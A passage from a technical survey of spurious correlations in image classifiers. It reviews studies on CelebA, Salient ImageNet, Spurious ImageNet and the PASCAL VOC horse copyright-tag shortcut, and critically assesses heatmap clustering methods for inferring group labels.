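The question matters in practice because Serianni and colleagues expect methods that rebalance the data, or that improve accuracy for particular groups, to struggle with blond hair. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports evidence against this. After ordinary training, the network recognised blond hair in 50.2% of the blond men in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains for the worst-performing group, raised this to 88.8%. If there is a hidden confounder, it did not prevent a large improvement for the group with the lowest accuracy.

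### What finer groups add

The usual groups for this task combine hair colour with gender, but CelebA's labels allow many other combinations. Le and colleagues took the same ordinarily trained network, which classified 89.4% of all test portraits correctly, and measured its accuracy separately for seven attributes. The table gives the results in percent, with their attribute "no beard" reversed to "beard".

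| Attribute | Not blond, without it | Not blond, with it | Blond, without it | Blond, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 78.5 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 50.2 |
| Beard | 85.7 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 37.5 |
| Heavy makeup | 92.6 | 79.6 | 88.9 | 99.3 |
| Lipstick | 94.6 | 79.4 | 82.1 | 99.1 |
| Young | 90.9 | 87.5 | 92.1 | 96.7 |
| Pale skin | 88.5 | 83.5 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Big nose | 85.8 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 86.9 |

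The network does even worse on blond people with beards than on blond men as a whole. The test set has 285 blond men and 64 blond people with beards. If all 64 are men, which is likely, the network gets 24 of them right (38%), compared with 119 of the other 221 blond men (54%). Gender alone does not explain the errors on bearded people. The beard, or something that goes with it, seems to make the network even less likely to answer "blond".

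Figures for groups this small are uncertain. A single portrait changes the figure for bearded blond people by 1.6 points, and Le and colleagues elsewhere report 42.3% for the same group, a difference of about three portraits.

The accuracies also depend on an unusual training set. Le and colleagues list 18,417 women with blond hair in it and only 1,558 without, whereas most women in the test set are not blond. This probably explains why the network classified so many women without blond hair as blond, and the 78.5% for that group should not be taken as typical of CelebA.

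Measuring accuracy for one attribute at a time does not show which attribute the network uses. Among people without blond hair, accuracy is 78.5% for women, 79.4% for those who wear lipstick, and 79.6% for those with heavy makeup. These groups must share many portraits, so the network may be using lipstick, makeup in general, or facial features unrelated to either. One could separate these possibilities by comparing women with and without lipstick while keeping makeup, age and other attributes the same.

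Crossing the attributes soon makes the groups too small for worst-group accuracy to be meaningful, since a group of one can only score 0% or 100%. Seven yes-or-no attributes and the label make 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The test set's 32,554 portraits average about 127 per combination, but they are spread very unevenly. The 64 blond people with beards are divided among 64 combinations of the other six attributes, an average of one portrait each. Some combinations, such as a bearded woman with heavy makeup, may have no portraits.

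Fine-grained group data also require a lot of labelling, which CelebA already has but most datasets lack. Le and colleagues avoid the labels by clustering the training images according to the network's internal features, in the hope that images with the same spurious attribute end up together. With eight clusters, 97.3% of the portraits were in a cluster where their gender was the majority. But hair colour alone predicts gender for 96.4% of the portraits in this training set, so clusters that merely separated blond from non-blond people would do almost as well.

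The clusters still helped repair the network. Le and colleagues removed about half of its weights, then briefly trained the rest on a more balanced selection of portraits. They chose which weights to remove so that portraits of the same class moved closer together across clusters and portraits within a cluster moved apart. Accuracy rose to 91.2% for blond men and 92.2% for blond people with beards, without any labels for gender or beards.

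In the repaired network, accuracy is at least 89.6% in every group formed from hair colour and gender, or from hair colour and beards. Grouping by hair colour and age shows a loss that is not visible in those groups, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 81.4% among people who are neither young nor blond.

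## ImageNet: sorting the attributes behind each class into core and spurious

Unlike Waterbirds and CelebA, most image collections have only class labels. ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each, but no list of the attributes a network might use to recognize each class. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) use a trained network to find candidate attributes, then ask people whether each one belongs to the object.

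### From hidden units to named attributes

The proposals come from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these units' activations plus a constant. Singla and Feizi chose an adversarially trained network, meaning one that has learned to classify images correctly despite small alterations designed to cause errors. Such networks are less accurate on ordinary images, but their units tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. The procedure has five steps:

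1. Take the training images that the network assigns to class i and compute the average activation of each unit j, written r̄_j(i).
2. Multiply it by the unit's weight w_ij in the score for that class, and keep the five units with the highest result: $\text{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{ij}$
3. For each of these units, find the five images assigned to the class that activate it most, and add a heatmap of where in the image the unit is active.
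4. Alter the images to increase the unit's activation, which exaggerates the pattern it responds to.
5. Show all this to five crowd workers, together with a definition of the class and three sample photographs. Ask them whether the attribute is part of the main object, a separate object or background.

If most workers choose "main object", the attribute counts as core for that class. Otherwise it counts as spurious.

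Step 4 is for cases where the heatmap alone is ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Increasing the unit's activation makes the wires more prominent, so the unit responds to wires. The heatmaps for eyeglasses in CelebA were ambiguous in the same way.

Earlier work looked for units associated with the network's mistakes. But a network can use a shortcut and still classify every available image correctly, so Singla and Feizi instead rank units by their contribution to the score.

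Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes, chosen mainly for unusually high or low accuracy. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, spread over 93 classes. They judged all five units spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The fourth and fifth units were spurious more often than the higher-ranked ones, so examining more units per class would probably reveal more spurious ones. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss attributes without a location, such as gender.

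### Why spurious attributes are harder to follow

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes. They report 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs, with at least one spurious attribute in 357 classes. (Adding up the two rounds gives 4,372 and 628, a small difference that they do not explain.)

Workers had based each verdict on only five images. To use a unit's heatmaps as masks on many more images, Singla and colleagues had to check that the heatmaps fell on the same attribute in those images too. They took the 260 images of each class that activated the unit most, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them. For 96.5% of core class-unit pairs, most workers saw the same attribute across the images, compared with 86.8% of spurious pairs.

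The likely reason is that a core attribute appears in most images of its class and a spurious one in only some. For example, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports a bird feeder in 15% of the training images in ImageNet's hummingbird class and part of one in another 15%. Only about 195 images therefore show a feeder clearly, so a list of 260 would have to include images with only part of a feeder or with something else that activates the unit. The first study used lists of 65 images, and workers confirmed 95% of its spurious pairs. The workers' instructions also differed between the two studies, so the longer lists may not explain the whole drop.

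### Adding noise to measure reliance

A worker's verdict concerns what an attribute is, and the importance score describes the adversarially trained network. To find out whether some other network relies on the attribute, Singla and Feizi add random noise where the heatmap is bright and measure the loss of accuracy:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here x is the image, z is random noise, m is the heatmap used as a mask with values from 0 to 1, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They prefer noise to blacking out the region because the networks have never seen images with black patches, so the patches themselves might lower accuracy. At σ = 0.25 a person can still see what the picture shows.

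A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images in the class "drake". Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious attribute, noise on at least one spurious attribute lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on at least one core attribute. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, since one unimportant core attribute can be enough.

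Singla and colleagues later found several faults in the averages over all classes. The core and spurious averages came from different images, and the masks overlapped, so noise meant for the background also fell on the object. In a revised test, they widened the core mask to cover more of the object, treated everything outside it as spurious, and used the same images for both measurements. This makes the two measurements comparable, but the test no longer isolates a named attribute. For a drake, the noise covers water, reeds and sky together.

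They summarise the result as relative core sensitivity (RCS):

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

In this formula, a_C is the accuracy with noise outside the core mask, a_S is the accuracy with noise on it, and ā is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so a network doesn't get a low score merely because both accuracies are high. Across 42 networks, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features.

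Three of their networks show why this conclusion needs care:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside core | Noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 88.1% | 91.2% | 71.8% | 0.52 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |

Noise outside the core lowered the transformer's accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the ResNet-50, yet the transformer has the lower RCS. For both networks, noise outside the core lowered accuracy roughly a quarter as much as noise on the core. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the formula adjusts for noise tolerance. The ResNeXt-50 became more accurate when noise covered the surroundings, so the surroundings had been lowering its accuracy overall on these images.

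### Heatmaps and outlined objects in RIVAL10

The masks in Salient ImageNet are heatmaps, so their edges are blurred. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had people draw the outlines instead. Their dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten broad classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Workers who had passed a test outlined the object in each image and every occurrence of 18 attributes, including beaks, wheels and floppy ears. On images with known answers, their attribute outlines had an average intersection over union of 0.745. A linear classifier given only an image's list of attributes identified its class 93.3% of the time.

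Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths with ten random draws each. With about 5,000 test images, that makes 350,000 trials per network. Singla and colleagues later adapted their formula into RCS, which is essentially the same but uses the core mask instead of the object's outline. All the networks were at least 90% accurate without noise.

On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise on the background, though the reverse was often true for ships and birds. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, far below those of ordinary ResNets. Salient ImageNet's list of attributes comes from an adversarially trained ResNet, so it may include background attributes that ordinary networks use less.

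Moayeri and colleagues then compared these results with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They applied a threshold of 0.5 to each map and measured its overlap with the object's outline. The average overlap was similar for all the networks, although their noise scores differed widely. Someone who chose a network by this overlap would have missed those differences.

This seems to conflict with Waterbirds, where the heatmaps moved off the bird as the background became more predictive. But Serianni and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their training images, while the networks in RIVAL10 differ in design and training method, which can affect both the shape of a heatmap and the tolerance for noise. It also isn't clear that either measure is a correct standard for judging the other.

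The heatmaps were more useful for finding suspicious images. Moayeri and colleagues sorted the images by how much brighter the heatmap was on the object than on the background. Those with the lowest values included ships surrounded by water and birds near branches or feeders, and the network had misclassified some of them.

### When a spurious attribute is harmful

People also use context, and a network that becomes more confident about a hummingbird when it sees a feeder is not necessarily at fault. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious attribute harmful if it is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. They distinguish two situations:

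- In a spurious class extension, the network applies the label to images outside the class. It labels a feeder without a bird "hummingbird", for instance.
- In a spurious shared feature, two classes have the attribute in common, but one has it more often. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, and the network labels many fountains "fireboat".

Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal a class extension if the test set has no pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

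To find candidates, Neuhaus and colleagues look at combinations of units. They multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the class, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training images of that class vary most. The class score can then be written as a sum of contributions from these components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

The components are orthogonal, so each tends to respond to a different kind of image, such as hummingbirds at feeders. By contrast, the five most important individual units often respond to much the same images.

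For each component, the method starts with a plain grey picture and alters it to increase α. If the altered picture shows a feeder but no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful feature. A machine-learning researcher examined ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions: the altered picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images that most activated the component all contained that same thing, and the Grad-CAM maps fell mostly outside the class object. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person checked them, which left 322 in 233 classes.

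For the decisive test, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million real photographs in OpenImages, a separate collection, by the component's contribution. From the 625 highest-ranked pictures that the adversarially trained network had assigned to the class, they kept those that did not show the class object but that three ordinary networks had also assigned to the class. This left 179 pictures for "freight car", whose spurious attribute is graffiti, and 77 for "hummingbird". Many of those 77 showed red flowers, so they also searched Flickr for pictures of feeders.

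All four networks therefore label some pictures of graffiti "freight car" and some pictures of feeders "hummingbird". These examples include only pictures that every network misclassified, so they don't show how often graffiti or a feeder causes this error.

The limited choice of labels also matters when interpreting the test. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include bird feeders, so any label for an empty feeder is in some sense wrong, and "hummingbird" is not the worst choice. Pictures of bees on a feeder are better evidence that the networks rely on the feeder, because "bee" is an available label and the networks still predicted "hummingbird".

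Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to provide a measurement that does not depend on a network's top answer alone. It has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, all showing the spurious attribute without the class object. Each picture had to receive the class label from at least two of the four networks. The score is the probability that a network gives a higher output for the class to a randomly chosen picture of the real object than to a randomly chosen picture with only the spurious attribute. A network that always gives the real object the higher output scores 1.

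The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 and an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.851. Part of that difference may come from how the pictures were selected, since the first network's components responded strongly to them. A vision transformer trained only on the 1,000 classes scored 0.850. The same design scored 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A separate label for the feeder seems to help, but it doesn't remove the problem.

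Neuhaus and colleagues also deleted the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score. This raised the adversarially trained network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors came from classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping had often removed the object from the test picture and the network had classified the picture correctly from the surroundings. An attribute that is harmful in this sense can therefore also help, which fits Khani and Liang's finding that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy.

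Singla and colleagues found both effects without using noise. For each class, they compared images the network had wrongly assigned to it with images the network had assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious activations and weaker core activations, which suggests that the spurious attributes caused the errors. In one such error, a cloudy sky apparently led the network to label a fireboat "airship". In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious attributes helped the network tell members of the class from other images. A flame, for example, helped it recognise a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture. The other 223 of the 324 classes they examined fit neither pattern.

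### How much depends on the workers' judgement

Whether an attribute is labeled core or spurious depends on what workers consider part of an object. One unit that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski", which few people would dispute. The keys around a space bar are harder to classify, because one worker might regard them as separate objects and another as part of what identifies a space bar. The workers' votes decide the label, and a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

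In the original noise test, a different vote by the workers would change only how the result is interpreted. If they had voted that water was part of what "drake" means, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as reliance on a core attribute.

In the revised test, the vote also affects the measurement, because the core mask determines where the noise goes. In 15 classes, workers judged all five units spurious, the worst possible verdict. These classes have no core mask, so the average leaves them out.

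A class can also appear free of spurious attributes because workers never saw the relevant one. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious attributes for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues examined the hummingbird units in the adversarially trained network that Singla and colleagues had used. The five units chosen for the class responded to similar images and none picked out the feeder, so it was missed before workers voted.

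Choosing photographs for Spurious ImageNet requires a simpler judgement. Two people have to agree that a picture contains a feeder and no hummingbird, but they don't have to decide whether feeders are part of the concept of a hummingbird. The judgement is harder for "bookshop", where the spurious attribute is a storefront and the labellers have to decide whether the shop sells books.

### Automatic discovery

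Later work has tried different ways to reduce the human effort. *SpurLens* (2025) has the language model GPT-4 suggest 32 possible spurious features for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, then measures how much each one affects recognition by models that process both images and text. For the tench, a freshwater fish, reeds produced the largest gap in both Llama 3.2 (22 points) and GPT-4o-mini (5.3 points). This approach can test only attributes that GPT-4 suggests, and taking the largest of 32 gaps favours features whose gaps are large by chance.

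*Corner Cases* (2025) finds that ImageNet favours large, centred objects and that background cues tend to be stronger where the core features are small. The same heatmap may therefore need to be read differently depending on whether a drake fills the picture or is in the distance.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for spurious attributes in the connections inside a vision transformer. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using internal features of which only a few are active at a time. Its weights show how strongly a feature in one layer is linked to a feature in a later one. For a given class, the method finds the feature with the most influence on the class score and examines the features linked to it:

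| Link to the class feature | Active together on images of the class | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious |
| Strong | Often | Causal |
| Weak | Often | Non-discriminative |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and feeders for "hummingbird", the same pairs Neuhaus and colleagues had found. No one had to label the images for these attributes or decide whether they belonged to the object. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features. Someone had to look at the images that activated each one to recognise it as graffiti or a feeder.

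There is some evidence that the links matter to the transformer's answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly linked features for a class with their average values, accuracy over 50 classes fell from 70% to 44%. Replacing random features reduced it only to 66%. But they present just two classes as examples of discovering spurious attributes, both with answers known in advance, and do not report how often the method flags something harmless. They also note that unrelated features can have strong raw links if they are rarely active together. They correct for this by weighting each link by how often its two features are active together, but this also weakens the links of rare attributes, which the method is supposed to find.

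A bigger difficulty is that the method identifies spurious attributes by their rarity. This works for feeders, which appear in a minority of hummingbird pictures, but water appears in most pictures of drakes, so the method would probably count a strong link from water to "drake" as causal. Chen and colleagues combine images from three collections to reduce the bias of any single one, but ducks are likely to be on water in all three.

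## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: finding groups by clustering heatmaps

The searches through ImageNet looked for units or features inside a network and then asked people what they responded to. One can also sort the heatmaps themselves. If a classifier uses a shortcut on some images of a class, the maps for those images should resemble each other and differ from the rest. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed this idea around a shortcut in a widely used collection of photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.)

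### The tag in the corner

Two classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics on small patches of the picture and passes them to a linear classifier. It scored 80.5%. The other, a deep network first trained to classify ImageNet images, scored 81.6%.

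Their heatmaps, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, were very different. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector model's maps were brightest in the bottom left corner, over a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs have this tag because they come from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing it. Test accuracy could not reveal the shortcut because the tag was as common in the test images as in the training images.

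Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some of the pictures. When they erased the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The bright patch in the corner of the heatmap disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector model now classified the car as a horse.

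These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because only the tag differed between the two versions of each picture. But they cover few pictures, and the model may already have been close to classifying the car as a horse because of the meadow. Results on the whole test set are consistent with the edits. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones, and the tag made little difference to the deep network.

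Only the Fisher vector model's heatmaps covered the show-jumping hurdle, although both models found horses more reliably in pictures with one. The deep network's heatmaps fell on the horse and the rider's knees. A comparison of groups alone would have suggested that both models used the hurdle as evidence. The horse's pose could explain the deep network's result, because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump appear tall and narrow, and both models did better on upright shapes. Erasing the hurdles would test more directly whether the models used them.

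### From single maps to clusters

It is easy to miss a shortcut like this when looking at heatmaps one at a time. Four out of five horse photographs have no tag, so a random sample of ten contains no tagged picture about 11% of the time. If only 1% of the pictures had the tag, even a sample of a hundred would contain no tagged picture 37% of the time. A single odd heatmap also doesn't show whether the model does the same thing on other images.

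Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a shortcut this way themselves. They had inspected the deep network's heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with those for aeroplanes. The network takes square pictures, so they had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this added mostly plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. They discovered this only by clustering the heatmaps, and then confirmed that filling the space differently strongly affected the output.

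Their method is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It has these steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. Set w_ij to 1 if maps i and j have a link and to 0 if they don't.
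4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the values w_ij and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. Small eigenvalues followed by a sudden jump, called an eigengap, suggest how many clusters there are.
5. Assign the maps to clusters and look at the images in each cluster to see what they have in common.

Step 4 works because L has one eigenvalue of zero for every set of maps with no links to the others. Suppose there are four maps, with a link between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. There is now only one zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still shows two clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L, so that they can compare classes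 of different sizes.)

The method found four clusters in the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures. One contained pictures the model recognised by the horse and rider, and another contained pictures it recognised by hurdles. The other two contained tagged pictures, one in portrait format and the other in landscape. Lapuschkin and colleagues count these as four strategies, but two of them rely on the same tag. Those two presumably formed separate clusters because the tag's position depends on the picture's format. Clustering can therefore split one shortcut into several groups. It may also merge different features that share a location, such as eyeglasses and the eyes behind them.

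When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the photographs grouped by scene and colour, and the tagged ones did not form a separate group. The deep network's heatmaps for horses formed a single main cluster. So the tag clusters came from how the Fisher vector model processed the pictures, not simply from how the pictures looked.

### Training with clusters in place of group labels

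Many methods for correcting a classifier require group labels for the training or validation images. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, instead infer the groups from heatmaps. They compute a heatmap for every validation image, cluster the heatmaps, and combine each image's cluster with its class label. With two classes and two clusters, this gives four inferred groups. An existing correction method can then use them as if they were the true groups.

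The main results use deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.8% after ordinary training to 92.6% after DFR with the inferred groups. DFR with the true group labels reached 92.1%.

That half-point difference doesn't show that clusters are better than true labels, because repeated runs of Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training for the worst group, vary by about 0.4 points on the same dataset. On the other four datasets, the inferred groups did up to 8 points worse than true labels. Still, they were good enough to replace most of the labelling, and they gave better results than GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the network's internal features instead of its heatmaps.

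This success shows that the clusters are useful, but not that each map is correct. This kind of clustering depends only on the distances between maps. If a faulty heatmap method swapped the bright and dark regions in every map, or rearranged the cells of every map in the same way, the distances would stay the same, and so would the clusters and the accuracy after retraining. But anyone who looked at one of these maps would draw the wrong conclusion about the image.

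Delzer and Bender found a similar mismatch in practice. On CelebA, maps that looked easy to interpret did not necessarily give good clusters, while on a set of artificial images, maps of lower visual quality often did. They conclude that clustering depends less on the quality of individual maps than on whether maps are consistent within a group and differ between groups.

### Testing the clusters against known groups

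In the same study, Delzer and Bender compared the clusters with the true groups. They used few images and a very strong spurious correlation, which they consider realistic conditions for medical research.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
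| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital of origin |
| Follicles | Growing or early-stage ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the spurious attribute and 98% of the other did not, so two groups had only ten images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98 to 2, so one group had ten images. Follicles kept its natural proportions.

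The clustering gave usable group labels for five of these nine versions. It failed completely on both versions of CelebA Blond and on asymmetric CelebA Smiling. On symmetric Camelyon17, it gave labels for only one of the two classes. The published accuracies give the share of correct images in each group that the clustering found. From these one can work out how many of the ten images in each tiny group it recovered:

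| Dataset version | Images assigned to the tiny groups | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 |

On symmetric CelebA Smiling, 96.4% of the group labels were correct. Assigning every image to the larger group in its class would have been correct 98% of the time, but those labels would be useless for correcting the network because they would leave the tiny groups empty. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of group labels, as it is of classifiers.

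Delzer and Bender blame the failures on complex attributes and very small groups. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the clustering found nine of the ten images in the tiny group. But in the other class, where each hospital supplied 250 images, only 332 of the 494 labelled images were correct, or 67%. Guessing would have given about half. On Follicles, whose smallest group had over a hundred images, 88% of the labels were correct. (The paper gives conflicting group sizes for this dataset.)

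Delzer and Bender counted a clustering as a success only if it found the expected attribute, so some of the failures may have found other attributes that the networks used. In Camelyon17, the clustering picked out images with a black bar across part of the tissue, which occurred only in the healthy class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these attributes and did not test whether the networks used them.

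The clustering also took more manual work than the term "automatic" suggests. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps. They tried many settings and judged the results knowing which attribute they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could find the same groups.

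Delzer and Bender's results differ most clearly from ExMap's on CelebA, where ExMap's worst-group accuracy came within 5 points of Group DRO's with true labels. Chakraborty and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used CelebA's much larger validation set, while Delzer and Bender trained small networks from scratch on 800 images. The two studies also measured success differently, and clusters that follow makeup or hairstyle may improve accuracy for blond men even if they don't separate people well by gender.

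### What wrong group labels cost

Delzer and Bender ran four correction methods with both the true groups and the clustered ones to find out how label errors affect the final classifier. DFR and Group DRO use the groups directly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the group labels to find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious attribute. P-ClArC then removes the component along that direction from every image's features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.

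The table shows accuracies averaged over the five versions with usable clusters. Average group accuracy weights all four groups equally. Without any correction, it was 63.7%, and worst-group accuracy was 22.3%.

| Method | Average group accuracy, true groups | Average group accuracy, clusters | Worst-group accuracy, true groups | Worst-group accuracy, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
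| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |

Using clusters instead of the true groups lowered average group accuracy by 1 to 4 points and worst-group accuracy by 2 to 11 points. On average, all four methods still did better than no correction. The loss was larger in individual cases, such as symmetric CelebA Smiling, where RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% with the true groups to 57.0% with the clusters.

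Not all of these differences come from wrong labels. On symmetric Squares, the clustering mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with the clusters and 79.6% with the true groups. Three errors are unlikely to have raised the score by 7 points. Delzer and Bender point out that the validation set contained only two images from each tiny group, so choosing the best settings depended partly on luck. Each result in the table is therefore quite noisy.

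The averages also leave out the cases where relying on clustering loses the most accuracy, which are those where it gives no usable labels at all. With the true groups, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3% on symmetric Camelyon17 and from 59.4% to 80.5% on asymmetric CelebA Smiling, but someone who relied on clustering would have had neither improvement.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. CFKD averaged 85.0% on the same five versions, better than any of the other methods, even when they used the true groups. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods lacked.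 Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Attributes without a location

A colour cast covers the whole picture, unlike a copyright tag, so a heatmap for a tissue image might highlight the same cells whether the network uses their shape or their tint. Clustering the heatmaps could then fail to find a separate group, and even a correct heatmap would not show which attribute mattered.

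Clustering can partly avoid this problem by using relevance scores from a deeper layer instead of the pixels. If one unit responds to colour and another to texture, each has its own score, even when both respond to the same part of the image. Delzer and Bender found that such scores from an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds almost perfectly for Squares, where the spurious attribute fills almost the whole picture. They found that a layer near the end of the network usually worked best for Camelyon17, but the colour cast remained hard to recover.

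The drawback is that people can't read these scores as a heatmap, so they have to look at the photographs in each cluster and work out what they share. A bright background is easy to spot this way, but a slight difference in tint between images from two hospitals is harder, especially if nobody suspects it.

Grouping images by the network's errors doesn't require a location. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, train a classifier that sends correctly classified images to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. It trains separate outputs for the branches and can split them again. If the network mostly follows the spurious attribute, the errors should come mainly from the minority groups, where that attribute points to the wrong class. Garg and colleagues calculate the share of minority images among the errors as

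$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the share of images whose spurious attribute matches the label, and ε is the share for which the network's answer doesn't match the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, they set ρ to 0.95 and ε to 0.02, which gives 72%. This assumes that the network misclassifies 98% of the minority images at the time of sorting. A network that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, so the sorting has to happen before the network memorises them.

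Garg and colleagues tested the branches against group labels that the method had not used for sorting. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 73% of the blond men in CelebA, and 84% of the coloured digits whose colour conflicted with their label. They contained only 47% of the benign skin lesions photographed without a coloured patch. These figures measure how much of each minority group the hard branches captured, but not how many other images they contained.

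Garg and colleagues use heatmaps differently, showing Grad-CAM images for a few members of each group. These images illustrate what the network might be using but don't test it, and a reader can't tell how typical they are. The paper has no heatmaps for attributes such as overall colour, and it is hard to see what they could add. Changing the colour of the digits and measuring the effect on the output would show whether the network uses colour.

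## Radiographs with planted marks: detecting a shortcut nobody has named

Delzer and Bender knew which attribute their clusters were supposed to reveal, but someone checking a new classifier usually doesn't know which attribute to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. To test whether heatmaps could help her find out, they needed networks whose shortcuts they knew for certain, so they planted the shortcuts themselves.

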